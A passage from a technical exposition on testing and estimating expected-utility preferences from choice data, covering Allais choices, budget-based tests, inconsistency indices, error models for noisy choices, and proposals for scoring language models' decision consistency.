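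The weights also define two compound lotteries, one over the options the chooser took and one over the options they rejected. The two lotteries have the same final probabilities, so someone who prefers each chosen option to the matching rejected one would have to prefer a lottery to itself.

Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, shows that choices that don't fit expected utility are "ex ante dominated" for some prior. This means that if someone picks the question at random, with suitable probabilities, a different set of answers gives a better lottery overall. Suppose an experimenter will carry out one of B's three answers, choosing the first with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.4. B's answers then give a 26% chance of Z and a 14% chance of W. The opposite answers would give 28% and 12%, with the same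 chances of X and Y.

B's mistake therefore loses a 2% chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. The original program gives the same number because a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value. Its largest margin for this record is −0.02, at u(X) = 0.38 and u(Y) = 0.67, where all three inequalities fail by exactly 0.02.

Lim and Strzalecki prove that if a record with m outcomes is inconsistent, some set of at most m choices in it is already inconsistent. B's contradiction reaches this limit for four outcomes because it uses four choices: three answers and the preference for Z over W.

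### The Allais choices

The most famous contradiction of this kind needs only two choices. In a common version of Allais's questions, the first offers

- 1 million for sure, or
- a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second offers

- an 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing, or
- a 10% chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people take the sure million in the first question and the chance of 5 million in the second. If they maximise expected utility, the first choice implies that u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides gives

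0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

The second choice implies that 0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0), and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m).

No utilities can satisfy both. The weights in the proof are equal, since adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 0.

Even so, checking the four axioms one at a time against this record would find no violation. Both Allais questions are mixtures of the same simpler question, which offers 1 million for sure against a 10/11 chance of 5 million. The record doesn't include an answer to that simpler question, so there is no pair of answers to test against the independence axiom. Lim and Strzalecki propose a stronger axiom that compares the differences between lotteries. If the difference between the options in one question is a positive multiple of the difference in another, the person must choose the corresponding option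 in both.

Longer records need versions of this axiom for three choices, four choices and so on. To check them all for n choices, the learner would have to go through 2ⁿn! arrangements of the record, about 3.7 billion for ten choices. Looking for the utilities themselves is much easier.

The Allais questions also help to separate real violations from random mistakes, because the options differ in the same way in both questions, which makes the gap in expected utility the same. Someone who maximises expected utility, but misjudges each lottery by a random amount of the same typical size, would take the riskier option equally often in both. Other well-known tests lack this property. One compares a choice between 3 for sure and an 80% chance of 4 with a choice between a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4. If utility equals money, the expected-utility gap is 0.20 in the first question but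 only 0.05 in the second, so random misjudgement affects the second more. Lim and Strzalecki suggest replacing the 80% gamble with a 75% chance of 3, a 20% chance of 4 and a 5% chance of nothing, which makes both gaps 0.05.

### When passing means little

Teacher B's three questions, including the one with the 65% gamble, have eight possible patterns of answers, and seven of them fit some utility function. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would pass seven times out of eight. The test therefore has little power, meaning people who don't follow the theory rarely fail it.

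Asking more questions about the same outcomes makes the test more powerful. As in the polyhedral methods, each question corresponds to a line through the possible values of u(X) and u(Y), and each region between the lines corresponds to one pattern of answers. Ten questions therefore create at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns (about 5%) can pass the test. The theory's VC dimension determines how many questions it takes before some pattern must fail.

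But asking more questions doesn't help if every question brings in new outcomes. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, the record will fit expected utility with probability 1, whatever the subjects choose and however many questions they answer. No two lotteries share a prize, so each question has its own unknown utilities, and the learner can always set them to match the answer.

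This affects choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, because its prizes were random. Rounding makes a violation possible in principle, but Lim and Strzalecki found that none of the 4,741 subjects could have violated expected utility on the questions they faced. The test gains some power if the utility function must also increase with money, because the order of the prizes then restricts their utilities. With that condition, 2,035 subjects faced questions that could have exposed a violation, and 414 of them committed one. The Allais choices violate expected utility even without that condition, so a random design of this kind can't detect them.

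A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often random answers would pass. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, use two measures that take this into account. Bronars power is the share of randomly generated records that fail the test. Selten's index of predictive success is the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of possible records that would pass. If 90% of people passed B's three-question test, the index would be 2.5 percentage points. If 60% passed a test with ten questions about the same four outcomes, the index would be at least 54 percentage points.

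### Choices from budgets

Economists often study purchases, which can provide more information than a choice between two options because the buyer turns down every other bundle they could have afforded. If someone buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that they like A at least as much as B. If B would have cost less, they must strictly prefer A, as long as they always want more of something.

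The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function of this more-is-better kind fits a record of purchases exactly when the record satisfies what economists now call the generalized axiom of revealed preference. The axiom forbids any chain of these comparisons that leads back to its starting point with at least one strict step. Afriat's theorem also shows that if any such function fits, so does a concave one, with diminishing returns (Echenique 2019, *New developments in revealed preference theory*). Purchases at fixed prices therefore can't show whether a general utility function is concave.

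Afriat's theorem allows any utility function over whole bundles, which is much looser than expected utility. Suppose a person can buy points that pay out only if it rains tomorrow and points that pay out only if it is sunny, and makes these two purchases:

| Budget | Price of a rain point | Price of a sun point | Rain points bought | Sun points bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
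| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 |

The second bundle would have cost 14 at the first set of prices, more than the buyer's budget of 5. The record has no cycle, so it passes Afriat's test.

However, no risk-averse person who maximises expected utility would make both purchases. When such a person spends a budget optimally, the last unit of money spent on each kind of point adds the same expected utility. In the first budget, rain points cost twice as much as sun points, so an extra rain point must add twice as much expected utility as an extra sun point. But the buyer has more rain points than sun points, and a risk-averse person gains less from an extra point the more points they have. Rain must therefore be at least twice as likely as sun. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that sun is at least twice as likely as rain.

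In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a general condition for subjective expected utility, in which the observer knows neither the utilities nor the beliefs. The observer lists pairs of purchased amounts, with the larger amount first. The two amounts may come from different budgets or different states of the world, such as rain and sun. Across the list, each state and each budget must appear first as often as second. The observer divides the price of the first amount in each pair by the price of the second, then multiplies the ratios together. The condition holds if the product is at most 1 for any such list.

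The test works because balancing the pairs cancels the unknown beliefs and the unknown value of an extra unit of money in each budget. This leaves only ratios of marginal utilities, none of which can exceed 1 for a risk-averse person. In the example, the pairs are 2 rain points with 1 sun point, and 6 sun points with 4 rain points. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, so the record fails. Echenique and Saito proved that any record that meets the condition fits subjective expected utility with a concave utility function. An observer who knows the probabilities first divides each price by the probability of its state, and then only the budgets need to balance.

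Someone who enjoys risk could maximise expected utility and still fail this test. Polisson and colleagues avoid assuming risk aversion by checking only a finite list of bundles in each budget. They take every amount that the person ever bought, add zero, and consider only the bundles that combine those amounts. The rain and sun purchases give five amounts (0, 1, 2, 4 and 6), which form a lattice of 25 bundles. The observer looks for utilities, increasing with the amount, that make each purchase at least as good as every affordable bundle on the lattice and strictly better than any that cost less. If such utilities exist for the five amounts, then a utility function over all amounts also fits the purchases. When the probabilities are known, these conditions are another set of linear inequalities.

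The rain and sun purchases fail the lattice test too, whatever the probabilities. In the first budget, the buyer could have bought 1 rain point and 2 sun points for 4 instead of 5, so rain must be more likely than sun. In the second, 6 rain points and 4 sun points would have cost 14 instead of 16, so sun must be more likely than rain.

### Measuring how badly a record fails

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) analysed the budget choices of 3,724 people and found that only five people's choices fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish one small slip from complete disorder, so researchers have proposed several ways to measure how far a person's choices are from fitting.

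The simplest measure is the smallest number of answers that the learner must discard before some utility function fits the rest. Economists call this the Houtman–Maks index. The fraction left over is the consistent share for the best-fitting utility function, which may not be the chooser's true one. For records with errors, Chambers and colleagues similarly estimate preferences by finding those that disagree with the fewest answers. Teacher B's record with the mistaken third answer has a consistent share of two thirds. But discarding any one of the three answers would restore consistency, so the count doesn't show which was the mistake. It also doesn't measure the size of the failure, which is small here because utilities of 0.38 for X and 0.67 for Y miss each inequality by only 0.02.

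Echenique and colleagues instead measure how wrong the probabilities a person acts on would have to be for the record to fit. These probabilities may differ from one choice to the next. The measure is the smallest number e for which the record fits when the relative likelihood of any two states is off by a factor of at most 1 + e. Suppose the buyer of rain and sun points knows that the two are equally likely. The first purchase makes sense only if the buyer treats rain as at least twice as likely as sun, and the second only if the buyer treats sun as at least twice as likely as rain. The smallest e is therefore 1. Echenique and colleagues prove that adjusting the prices or the utilities of the states gives the same number, so one can't tell from e which of these the buyer got wrong. Since the worst choice can determine e, they suggest recalculating it without one or two of the choices.

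The most widely used measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. The observer multiplies every budget by the same fraction, which removes some of the comparisons between bundles, and finds the largest fraction at which the remaining comparisons are consistent. A record with no cycles scores 1, so the rain and sun purchases score 1 even though they violate expected utility. For this reason, Echenique and colleagues argue that the CCEI is the wrong tool for expected utility. Whether choices fit that theory depends on relative prices, and the CCEI changes only the size of the budget.

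One remedy is to calculate the CCEI for expected utility directly. With rain and sun equally likely, the two purchases score 0.8, because the buyer could have bought the same lottery as in the first purchase for 4 instead of 5. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, calculate the index for a series of theories, each stricter than the one before. Each drop in the score measures how much worse the choices fit when one more requirement is added.

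Many papers interpret a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the person wasted 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste means the person could have got the same benefit for less money, and it is unclear what the benefit would be when no utility function fits the choices. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index but interpret it more carefully. If the score is 0.8, there is some utility function under which the person could not have saved more than about 20% on any purchase while doing equally well. Under every utility function, there is at least one purchase on which they could have saved almost 20%. The index therefore describes the worst purchase and does not measure the total waste across purchases.

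This makes the CCEI a poor guide to which of two people is more consistent. Echenique describes two shoppers who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. One follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten and the other alternates between the two sets, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. Counting the choices that must be discarded to make each record consistent does separate them, because the count is one for the first shopper and five for the second.

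### Scoring language models without labels

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using measures like these to evaluate and train language models. Most evaluations need labels, such as correct answers or human ratings, but tests of consistency need only the model's answers to invented choice problems. The researcher calculates a penalty that is zero when the answers fit the theory. This penalty can be reported as a score or added to the training loss. Andrews stresses that the underlying theorems give necessary and sufficient conditions. If a model's answers meet them, no further test of the same answers could find a violation of that standard of rationality.

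The first of Andrews's three penalties applies to stated probabilities and is the largest profit, per unit staked, that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. The second applies to budget choices and is 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). This second penalty can miss a violation if a bundle in a cycle costs exactly the available budget, because shrinking the budget even slightly removes the comparison with that bundle. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem with probability 1.

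The third penalty uses Echenique and Saito's condition for subjective expected utility. The measure e is not ideal for training because it often doesn't respond to small improvements, since it depends only on the order of the amounts chosen. For example, e stays the same if the buyer changes the second purchase from 4 rain points and 6 sun points to 4.8 and 5.6, which costs the same and is closer to even. Andrews counts one amount as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by some fraction, and looks for the largest fraction at which the record meets the condition. That fraction rises from 0.67 to 0.86 after the change, so the penalty falls from 0.33 to 0.14.

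Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and asking the same question in several wordings. Any contradiction caused by a change of wording counts against the model. The proposal is theoretical, and Andrews knew of no published test of Echenique and Saito's condition on a language model. Subjective expected utility may be too strict a standard, because it rules out a preference for known over unknown probabilities, which some people would want in a system that faces real uncertainty.

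Andrews also warns that a model can choose coherently while pursuing a terrible objective, and recommends these penalties only as a complement to other evaluations and training signals. A model that maximised expected utility but ranked W, X, Y and Z in the reverse order of the hidden reward would get a perfect score on every one of these tests.

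## Estimating utilities when some answers are mistaken

One of Teacher B's three inconsistent answers was a mistake, but the record alone doesn't show which. To estimate utilities from a record like this, a learner needs an error model, which is an assumption about how often and on which questions a chooser picks the option they like less. Several error models can fit the same answers equally well but give different utility estimates.

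### Slips, misjudgements and changes of taste

The simplest error model is the constant tremble. The chooser picks the less preferred option with the same small probability ε on every question:

P(L over M) = 1 − ε if EU(L) > EU(M), and ε if EU(L) < EU(M).

The Bayesian observer who expected either teacher to err 10% of the time used this model. It suits slips such as pressing the wrong button, which are as likely on an easy question as on a hard one, but not errors of judgement, which should be more common when the two options are almost equally good.

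Additive noise captures errors of judgement. The chooser estimates the expected utility of each lottery with a random error, then takes the lottery that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the result is the logit model:

P(L over M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[EU(L) − EU(M)]/σ)).

If the errors instead follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit model:

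P(L over M) = Φ([EU(L) − EU(M)]/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. In both models, the choice is a coin toss when the options are equally good, and the chooser becomes more reliable as the gap grows. Chen and Liu point out that the Gumbel distribution has slightly heavier tails than the normal, so the logit model leaves more room for gross mistakes.

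In random expected utility, the chooser makes no mistakes but has changing tastes. For each question, he or she draws a vNM utility function from some distribution and follows it exactly, so

P(L over M) = the probability of drawing a function u for which EU(L) > EU(M),

leaving ties aside. The same formula describes answers pooled from many teachers who each have fixed tastes. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice probabilities fit this model exactly when they meet four conditions:

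- Monotonicity: adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be the choice.
- Linearity: mixing every option with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is the independence axiom restated for random choice.
- Extremeness: the chooser never takes an option that is a mixture of other options on the menu, except perhaps to break a tie.
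- Mixture continuity: the probabilities change smoothly, without jumps, as the proportions in a mixture change.

### A logit fit to 200 answers

Suppose a learner asks a teacher to choose between X for sure and a gamble that gives Z with a 40% chance and W otherwise. As before, W has utility 0 and Z has utility 1. The learner asks 100 times, and the teacher takes X 73 times. The learner then raises the chance of Z to 60% and asks another 100 times, and the teacher takes X 27 times.

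In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds of taking X equals the gap in expected utility divided by σ. The two questions therefore give two equations:

[u(X) − 0.4]/σ = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.995

[u(X) − 0.6]/σ = ln(27/73) ≈ −0.995

Adding them gives u(X) = 0.5, which is Teacher B's utility for X. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.2/σ ≈ 1.99, so σ is about 0.1. At this noise level, the teacher picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap in expected utility is 0.1, 88% of the time when it is 0.2, and 95% of the time when it is 0.3. Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.016, so a 95% confidence interval for u(X) runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. Teacher A's value of 0.25 is well outside this interval.

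The other error models fit these answers just as well. The probit model also gives u(X) = 0.5, with s at about 0.16. The tremble model gives ε = 0.27 but allows any value of u(X) between 0.4 and 0.6, because a tremble is equally likely however close the options are. Under random expected utility, u(X) is above 0.6 in 27% of the draws, below 0.4 in another 27%, and between 0.4 and 0.6 in the remaining 46%.

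To find out which model is right, the learner has to ask different questions. The table shows how often the teacher would take the first option under each model. If a lottery's stated chances add up to less than 100%, the remainder is the chance of W.

| Question | Tremble | Logit | Random expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or a 40% chance of Z | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| X or a 60% chance of Z | 27% | 27% | 27% |
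| X or a 90% chance of Z | 27% | 2% | 27% or less |
| 50% chance of X or a 20% chance of Z | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| 50% chance of Z or a 40% chance of Z | 73% | 73% | 100% |

The fourth question halves every chance in the first. This also halves the gap in expected utility, which makes logit errors more common. Lim and Strzalecki's equal gaps avoid this problem.

In the last question, the logit model implausibly predicts that someone who understands the question would take the smaller chance of the same prize 27% of the time. But random expected utility is too strict here, since it gives even one such mistake probability zero. A learner can avoid this problem by adding a small tremble to random expected utility.

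The models do agree about roughly where the teacher switches from X to the gamble. In each, the teacher chooses X more than half the time against a 40% chance of Z and less than half the time against a 60% chance. A learner that can keep adjusting the probability can therefore look for the value at which the choices split evenly, without an exact formula for the errors. It only has to assume that the teacher picks the preferred option more often than not. (Under random expected utility, the even split gives the median of u(X).) A learner can also avoid the formula by choosing the utility function that disagrees with the fewest answers.

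### What error rates add to sure outcomes

The formula matters much more when the learner asks only about sure outcomes. Suppose Teacher B answers with logit noise of scale 0.1. B chooses X over W 99.3% of the time, Y over X 95.3% of the time and Z over Y 88.1% of the time, so the log-odds are 5, 3 and 2. Dividing each by their total, 10, and adding the results cumulatively from W gives utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for W, X, Y and Z, which are exactly B's.

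The learner seems to have recovered B's utilities without offering a gamble, even though choices between sure outcomes could not distinguish Teacher A from Teacher B earlier. The teachers made no mistakes then. Now the learner can use B's error rates, which the logit formula converts into distances between utilities. If B trembled instead, all three rates would be the same, and the learner could infer only the order of the outcomes. A learner who applied the probit formula to the three observed rates would get about 0.46 for X and 0.78 for Y.

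These differences are small, but the error can be much larger. Suppose Teacher A gambles by expected reward but, when comparing sure rewards, finds large numbers harder to tell apart than small ones, so that the noise acts on their square roots. A's answers about sure outcomes would then look like B's. The logit fit would give X a utility of 0.5 and predict that A prefers X to a 40% chance of Z, but A prefers the gamble. This mismatch is possible because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms connect utilities to choices between lotteries, not to error rates.

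The same issue arises in machine learning. Chen and Liu note that researchers use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model to learn reward functions for language models from comparisons. This model is the logit formula with a score for each item. When the items are fixed texts rather than lotteries, the order of the scores reflects which texts people prefer, but the distances between scores depend on the noise assumption.

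### Answers that are too consistent

Fitting a logit model requires some inconsistency in the answers. Suppose the teacher is offered each of two choices 100 times, and always takes X over a 40% chance of Z but never over a 60% chance. With u(X) at 0.5 and σ at 0.1, the probability of getting these 200 answers is less than 10⁻²⁷. With σ at 0.01 it is 0.99, and it keeps rising towards 1 as σ falls, so no positive value of σ fits best. Statisticians call this complete separation.

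Chen and Liu deal with this by setting a minimum value for σ before fitting. For these 200 answers, the best fit then has σ at that minimum and u(X) at 0.5. But the answers show only that u(X) is between 0.4 and 0.6. The fit lands on the midpoint because the assumed noise is symmetric, so the apparent precision comes from that assumption rather than from the teacher's answers.

### Fitting a whole utility curve

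With many possible rewards, the learner has to estimate a whole curve along with the noise scale. Chen and Liu do this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the utilities and σ that make the observed answers most probable. If Δₖ is the expected utility of the option taken in question k minus that of the option left, the logarithm of this probability is

ℓ(u, σ) = −Σₖ ln(1 + e^(−Δₖ/σ)).

Because u is divided by σ, searching over the two separately is awkward, so Chen and Liu search over the rescaled utilities v(x) = u(x)/σ. These run from 0 for the worst reward to 1/σ for the best. The function ℓ is concave in v, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The learner can also require that utility rises with the reward, that its slope never increases, and that its slope stays below a known limit, since each of these is a linear condition on v. The problem is then a convex program,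 which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing v by its largest value gives u, and dividing 1 by that value gives σ.

The answers depend only on the utilities of rewards that appear in the questions, so the program estimates those and joins them with straight lines. Any other curve that meets the same conditions and passes through the same points fits equally well. Because the slope can't increase, all such curves lie on or above the straight lines.

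Sometimes the best fit has infinite noise, which amounts to treating the teacher as a coin-tosser. Chen and Liu prove that this happens exactly when no permitted utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. This is a much weaker requirement than rationalising every choice. For Teacher B's three inconsistent answers, the difference in totals is

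[u(X) − 0.4] + [u(Y) − 0.5 − 0.5u(X)] + [0.65 − u(Y)] = 0.5u(X) − 0.25,

which is positive whenever u(X) is above 0.5. The fit therefore has a finite noise scale, even though no utility function fits all three answers. But it isn't a useful fit. If the learner assumes only the ranking of the outcomes, the most likely utilities are 1 for X, Y and Z alike, with σ at about 0.94. Three answers are too few to estimate two utilities and a noise scale.

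Asking one question many times is not enough either. If the learner knows only that the teacher chose X over a 40% chance of Z in 73 of 100 trials, then u(X) = 0.5 with σ = 0.1 and u(X) = 0.7 with σ = 0.3 both fit perfectly. When the questions involve N possible rewards, including the worst and best, the learner has N − 1 unknowns to estimate, which are N − 2 utilities and the noise scale. Chen and Liu prove that the estimates are unique if the noise is finite and the record includes N − 1 linearly independent questions, meaning that the difference between the lotteries in one question is never a sum of multiples of the differences in the others. The 40% and 60% questions are independent, so together they determine both u(X) and σ.

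### How fast the estimates improve

Chen and Liu show that, with K answers to sufficiently varied questions about N rewards, the error in the rescaled utilities shrinks at least as fast as √(N/K), up to a constant. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many answers, and covering twice as many rewards with the same error takes twice as many answers. Drawing straight lines between the rewards adds an error of order 1/N if the rewards are evenly spread. To recover the whole curve, the learner must therefore keep adding rewards, but more slowly than it adds answers. If the questions are redundant, the error may not go to zero however many answers the learner collects.

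These results suggest a questionnaire design. In each round, the learner asks questions that cover all the rewards used so far and differ from one another as much as possible, plus one question that introduces a new reward. The number of answers then grows roughly as the square of the number of rewards.

The bounds are a better guide to the rate of improvement than to the number of answers needed, because they include a constant that grows exponentially as the minimum noise scale falls. For the two questions about X, if the learner sets the minimum σ at 0.1, v can range from 0 to 10. The bound then requires about 6 × 10²¹ answers to guarantee with 95% probability that the error in v is at most 1, while the usual large-sample approximation gives about 2,400.

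Chen and Liu also tested their method on a simulated investor with a risk-averse utility function over sums up to $100,000, averaging each result over 30 runs. In tests with 50 possible sums and up to 5,000 answers, the error fell steadily with more answers when the program estimated σ along with the utilities. It barely fell when they fixed σ at a tenth or ten times its true value. Requiring utility to rise with money, and its slope never to increase, made the estimates improve faster.

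In another test, with 200 possible sums, they compared questions that were varied enough for a unique solution with questions that were not.

| Answers | Largest error in v, varied questions | Largest error in v, redundant questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.407 | 0.481 |
| 500 | 0.254 | 0.361 |
| 1,000 | 0.154 | 0.236 |

Varied questions clearly help, but even the smallest error here is too large to be useful. The investor's true σ was 10, so the true values of v run only from 0 to 0.1. Ignoring the answers and setting every value of v to zero would give a largest error of 0.1, which is smaller than the program's largest error with 1,000 answers.

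With σ at 10, the simulated investor's answers were so noisy that it chose $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Real people are far more reliable, so the test may understate how well the method would work on them. The test confirms that the error falls as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that 1,000 answers are enough to recover anyone's utility function.

Chen and Liu then use the estimated utilities to choose an investment portfolio, and argue that the choice is robust to both response error and estimation error. Robustness to response error follows directly from the model. The noise has the same distribution for every portfolio, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The claim about estimation error covers only uncertainty about the utility curve between the estimated points. If the points themselves are wrong, the chosen portfolio may be wrong too.

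### Learning the noise without learning the utilities

The noise scale can be easier to estimate than the utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studies choosers whose beliefs are also unknown. He replaces the noise scale with its inverse, the sensitivity α = 1/σ. A chooser with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large α almost always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utilities again run from 0 to 1.

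The log-odds between two options equal α times the difference in their expected utilities. An option's expected utility depends on both beliefs and utilities, and many combinations give the same number. For example, a chooser who values an option at 0.6 may think it has a 60% chance of Z and a 40% chance of W, or may think it has a 20% chance of Z and an 80% chance of X and give X a utility of 0.5. Choices that involve this option won't show which is true.

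Helzner simulated choosers with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters with a Bayesian model. This kind of model can also handle complete separation, because the prior on α keeps its estimate finite. In 50 simulations, the estimates of α had little bias on average, and 45 of the 90% intervals contained the true value, as expected. The intervals were wider when α was large, and the model underestimated the largest values. It recovered beliefs and utilities much less well, with wide intervals that were hardly narrower than the ranges it had started with.

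Lotteries with known probabilities should help, because their expected utilities don't depend on the chooser's beliefs. Helzner proves that choices between sufficiently varied lotteries make α and the utilities identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them uniquely. He then compared two sets of 50 choices. In the first, every choice was between options with unknown probabilities, while the second had 25 such choices and 25 between lotteries. Over 100 simulations, the mixture narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only about 0.8%, and the typical error didn't detectably change.

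The mixture didn't detectably improve the estimates of α either. But increasing the number of choices with unknown probabilities from 25 to 50 cut the typical error in α by 27%.

Noise explains much of the weak result for utilities. When a teacher is close to indifferent between X and a gamble, the standard error of u(X) after n answers is about 2σ/√n, even if the learner already knows σ. Helzner's simulations drew α from a distribution with a median of 1, and at that value 25 answers give a standard error of 0.4, which is nearly half the scale. If σ were 0.1, as in the 200-answer example, 25 answers would give a standard error of 0.04. Utilities are therefore hard to recover from a few dozen answers when the teacher is very noisy, but not necessarily when the teacher is more reliable. Helzner also didn't choose the lotteries to be especially informative, and he suggests that better lotteries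 and larger samples would help.

### Measuring the sensitivity of two language models

Helzner applied the method to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation, and in the other they chose between gambles on urns, some with unknown contents. He varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures.

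| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 |

On the urn task, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity to expected utility, α, fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. At these values, if two options differ by 0.05 in expected utility, GPT-4o would pick the worse one about 0.4% of the time at temperature 0 and 7% at temperature 1.5.

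The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. It therefore doesn't show that the two models respond differently to temperature.

The estimates of α also depend on more than the models' final choices. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, and separate software converted the text into 32 numbers that the statistical model used to infer beliefs. A fall in α could come from worse assessments, less careful choices, or information lost in the conversion. Beliefs weren't identifiable in this design, because the statistical model had at least 64 free parameters for them and the options supplied only 29 independent differences in expected utility. A model that avoided options with unknown probabilities could therefore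 look like one with pessimistic beliefs. Helzner compares values of α only within the same task and setup for these reasons, and doesn't treat them as general scores for rationality.

### When more risk aversion looks like less

A more risk-averse person should choose safe options more often. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that the usual models with additive noise can violate this principle. Such violations can make a person's risk aversion impossible to identify or bias the estimate.

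Suppose a teacher's utility for a reward of x points is (x/100)ᵃ, where the exponent a is 1 for Teacher A, 0.5 for Teacher B and 0.1 for Teacher C. A lower exponent means more risk aversion, so Teacher C is extremely risk-averse. All three choose between Y for sure and a coin toss between X and Z, with logit noise of scale 0.1.

| Teacher | Exponent | Utility of Y | Expected utility of the coin toss | Takes Y |
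|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.640 | 0.625 | 54% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 62% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.935 | 55% |

C is much more risk-averse than B but takes the safe option less often. For C, even X has a utility of 0.87, so X, Y and Z are close together near the top of the scale. This makes the gap between the options small, so the noise has more effect. A learner who saw C's 55% and knew that σ was 0.1 could not tell whether the exponent was 0.1 or about 0.94. An exponent of 0.94 would make C almost indifferent to risk.

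Apesteguia and Ballester recommend making the risk-aversion parameter random instead. If the exponent varies from one choice to the next, a teacher takes Y whenever it is below about 1.13, and C would take Y almost every time. This is a form of random expected utility, so it also needs a tremble to allow for obvious slips.

Another reply is to keep additive noise but ask better questions. When the choice is between X and a gamble on Z and W, the gap in expected utility is u(X) minus the probability of Z. More risk aversion raises u(X), so it always makes the teacher more likely to take X. One extra question of this kind separates the two explanations. When the choice is between X and a 60% chance of Z, C takes X about 94% of the time, while a teacher with an exponent of 0.94 takes it about 4% of the time.

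Helzner responds to the objection by putting all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and comparing choosers only within one design. That makes estimates of α easier to compare, but it doesn't prevent the reversal, because the utilities of A, B and C are already on that scale.

### Why some assumption about errors is unavoidable

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a more basic objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Behaviour depends on what someone wants and on how they turn those wants into choices. They call this second part the planner, and prove that for any behaviour and any preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. So even observing every choice a person would ever make can't reveal what the person wants, unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

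The 200 answers about X fit a teacher who gives X a utility of 0.5 and usually picks the better option. They are equally consistent with a teacher who has exactly the opposite preferences, liking W best and Z least, and usually picks the worse option. They also fit a teacher who is indifferent between all the outcomes and answers by habit. All three would answer every future question in the same way, so more data can't distinguish them.

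Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't separate a person's preferences from their mistakes by choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be. One such explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what he or she does. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour.

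Every error model in this section makes such an assumption. Trembles with ε below one half and additive noise with a positive σ both imply that the chooser picks the preferred option more often than not. Random expected utility assumes that every choice is correct for the chooser's tastes at that moment. The choices alone can't justify these assumptions, but other evidence can support them. For example, if a teacher calls an answer a mistake and changes it after a second look, the original answer was more likely an error than a true preference. The teacher with opposite preferences is also far-fetched, since he or she would have to pick the less preferred option most of the time.

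For choices between lotteries, the learner needs to assume little more than that the teacher picks the preferred option more often than not. The point where the choices split evenly then reveals the utility. But systematic errors can violate even this assumption. If Teacher B distorts probabilities, as in the earlier standard-gamble example, the choices will split evenly at 60% instead of 50%, and thousands more questions of this kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong number.

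## How many choices are needed when the answers are consistent

Suppose a teacher never makes mistakes or distorts probabilities, so that every answer follows one fixed vNM utility function. The learner can then discard any utility function that conflicts with even one answer. The number of answers needed depends on who picks the questions and whether the goal is to predict further choices or to recover the utilities themselves.

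### When fitting preferences converge on the true one

As Chambers and colleagues proved in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, preferences that fit a growing record of choices converge on the true one under certain conditions. Apart from a few technical ones, the conditions are:

- Local strictness: a slight change to two equally good options can make either one strictly better.
- A closed class: if a sequence of preferences that the learner considers possible converges, the learner also considers its limit possible.
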